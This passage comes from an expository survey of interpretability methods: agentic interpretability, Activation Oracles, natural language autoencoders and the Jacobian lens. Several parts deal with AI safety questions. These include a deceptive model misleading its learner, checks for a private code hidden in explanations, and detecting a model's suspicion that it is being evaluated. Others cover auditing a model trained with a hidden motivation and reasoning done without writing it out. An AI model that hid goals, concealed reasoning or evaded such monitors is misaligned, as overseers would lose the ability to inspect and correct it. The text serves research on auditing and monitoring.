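A description is the same for every reader. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues propose that a language model should teach people about itself over many turns of conversation, keeping track of what each person knows and misunderstands. They call this agentic interpretability and contrast it with inspective methods, which examine the network's internal parts.

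They imagine a version of AlphaZero, built on a language model, that tutors a chess player. It would identify that the player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, introduce a concept under an invented name such as "super_chess_37", set puzzles at the right difficulty and answer questions. The idea comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best from tasks they can't yet do alone but can do with guidance. Such a tutor would address a weakness of the grandmaster experiment, in which players could not ask why a move was good. However, the proposal is a position paper, and its examples are hypothetical.

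Such a tutor is hard to evaluate because the learner's questions are part of the explanation. Raters who look at the same feature display see the same evidence, but learners who ask different questions get different explanations from then on. If a learner has three plausible replies at each of ten turns, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible conversations, so a researcher can't repeat one exactly or change one element while holding the rest constant. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues call this a "human-entangled-in-the-loop" problem. People also differ in background, and nobody can directly check an explanation of a concept that is beyond human knowledge.

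The paper suggests using language models as substitute learners where appropriate, while still measuring practical results such as whether developers find faults faster. Such substitutes are a doubtful solution for unfamiliar concepts, because a language model may already have the concept that a person lacks. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which uses language models to test how easy other models are to interpret, says it is unclear how well such tests measure interpretability for people.

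A tutor that tracks what a learner believes can also fit its explanation to those beliefs, so the learner may find it very clear and rate it highly even if it is wrong. New puzzles, solved without the tutor, would expose an explanation that teaches nothing, but not one that teaches sound chess unrelated to the network's concept. A test for the concept itself would have learners predict the network's moves in positions where the concept and ordinary good advice favour different ones.

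Kim, Hewitt and colleagues also describe "open-model surgery", in which researchers change the model's internal activity while it explains itself. If removing a concept's vector changed the model's move but not its explanation, the explanation would be suspect. They consider inspective methods better suited to safety-critical work, because a deceptive model could mislead the person it is teaching.

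### Turning activations into text

Since late 2025, several tools have produced text from a model's activations without relying on the model's own descriptions of itself. An Activation Oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations that researchers insert into its prompt. Researchers could ask it, for instance, what the activations encode about a model's user. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tested these tools on tasks very unlike their training data, because earlier tools of this kind had been tested only narrowly.

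A correct answer doesn't always show that an oracle has detected a concept in the activation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that the oracle may instead reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and infer the answer from that text. For example, if a model processes a letter from a nurse and the oracle correctly answers that the writer is a nurse, the model may have represented the writer's profession, or the oracle may have recovered the words "my ward" and inferred the profession from them. Only questions whose answers can't be inferred from the text can distinguish these cases. The paper also lists hallucination and vagueness among the faults of existing oracles.

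Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, need no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two modified copies of a language model together. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation vector into a few paragraphs of English. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the English and tries to rebuild the vector. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) observes, English text takes the place of the learned dictionary in a sparse autoencoder. The main score is the fraction of variance explained:

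FVE = 1 − (average ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖²)/(average ‖**h** − **h̄**‖²)

Here **h** is the original vector, **ĥ** the rebuilt one and **h̄** the average vector. If the average squared error is 0.15 for the rebuilt vectors and 0.5 for the average vector, the score is 0.7. Both copies are first trained on Claude's summaries of the text that precedes each activation. This initial training gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

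This score involves no human judgement, so it doesn't reward a verbalizer for pleasing raters. But it doesn't require the verbalizer to explain the concept either. The reconstructor is a copy of the model's own early and middle layers, so if the English text quotes the input, it can recompute the activation from the quotation. For feature 1544, the text "a base64 string containing ICAgICAg" might be enough to rebuild the vector without any mention of encoded text. That text would identify the activation without explaining it, the distinction in the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*.

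Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the two copies had developed a private code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly. This is good evidence against a code hidden in the wording, but it doesn't rule out explanations that loosely quote the input, which could still score well after the same changes.

Editing an explanation is a better test of whether it states the concept. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit words to mouse words, rebuilt the vector from each version and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then rhymed on the new theme in roughly half the attempts. This may only show that the edit promotes the word "mouse".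 In another test, the researchers asked Claude for an odd number but told it that even numbers earned a reward, and it usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. The edit didn't say to choose odd numbers, so "reward" seems to describe something that influences the choice.

### Fluent text with false details

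The explanations contain many false statements about the input. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often right than details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. Recurrence should be treated as cautiously as agreement between raters, because one verbalizer can repeat a mistake when it reads similar activations. Deleting true statements harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual statement was true.

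Anyone can check statements about the input against the input itself, but there is no such record for statements about what the model is thinking. The researchers therefore tested one kind of statement, that Claude suspects it is being evaluated, by changing conditions that should affect this suspicion. They compared evaluations with real use, made evaluations more realistic, and directly steered the model's awareness of being evaluated. The explanations changed as predicted each time. Steering provides the strongest evidence, because a tool that only recognised test-like text could pass the other two tests.

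It is less clear how errors change with training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat while the writing got worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased in models including Qwen and Gemma, even as the explanations became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen therefore scores usefulness, support and writing quality separately.

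Chen's Flow-NLA also changes what the reconstructor has to predict, from a single best guess to the full distribution of activations that fit an explanation. Suppose one explanation fits activations of −1 and 1 equally often, and another fits 0 three quarters of the time and −2 and 2 an eighth of the time each. The best single guess is 0 in both cases, with an average squared error of 1, so ordinary reconstruction can't distinguish the explanations although they mean different things. Flow-NLA kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of false details.

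Practical tests measure whether the text helps someone find a known answer. In one test, researchers trained a Claude model to have a hidden motivation behind many odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an automated auditor without access to the training data identified the motivation 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent of the time with other tools, so most attempts failed even with an NLA. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether NLAs reveal that a hint misled a model or that the model silently made something up. All their scores improved early in training, but longer training could lower some of them, so training for better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better audits. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*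 (2026) compares different tools by giving their text to the same monitor.

The Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers, gives tokens instead of paragraphs. It uses measurements of how small changes in a layer's activations affect later activations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations and largely discarding groups that gave poor readings. They judge it by how reliably it shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. This test requires problems whose steps are already known. A concept with no word for it could appear at best as a cluster of related tokens, and a rater might mistake the most familiar token for the concept's name.

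In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) sees a greater need to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. As models grow more capable, more of their thinking may take place without appearing in what they write, so people who read only the output may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. For now, Anthropic tries to confirm what NLAs suggest with independent methods before fully trusting it, and finds NLAs too expensive to run on every token of a long transcript.

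For unfamiliar concepts, the part of an activation that the English explanation fails to capture may matter most. A score of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20 to 40 percent of the variance unexplained. Some of that is probably noise or detail that didn't fit in a few paragraphs, but it could also include a concept that has no English description. Researchers could subtract the rebuilt vector from the original and look for directions in the remainder that recur across many inputs. If removing such a direction consistently changed the model's predictions, the model would be using something that the explanations had left out, even if they seemed complete to a reader.
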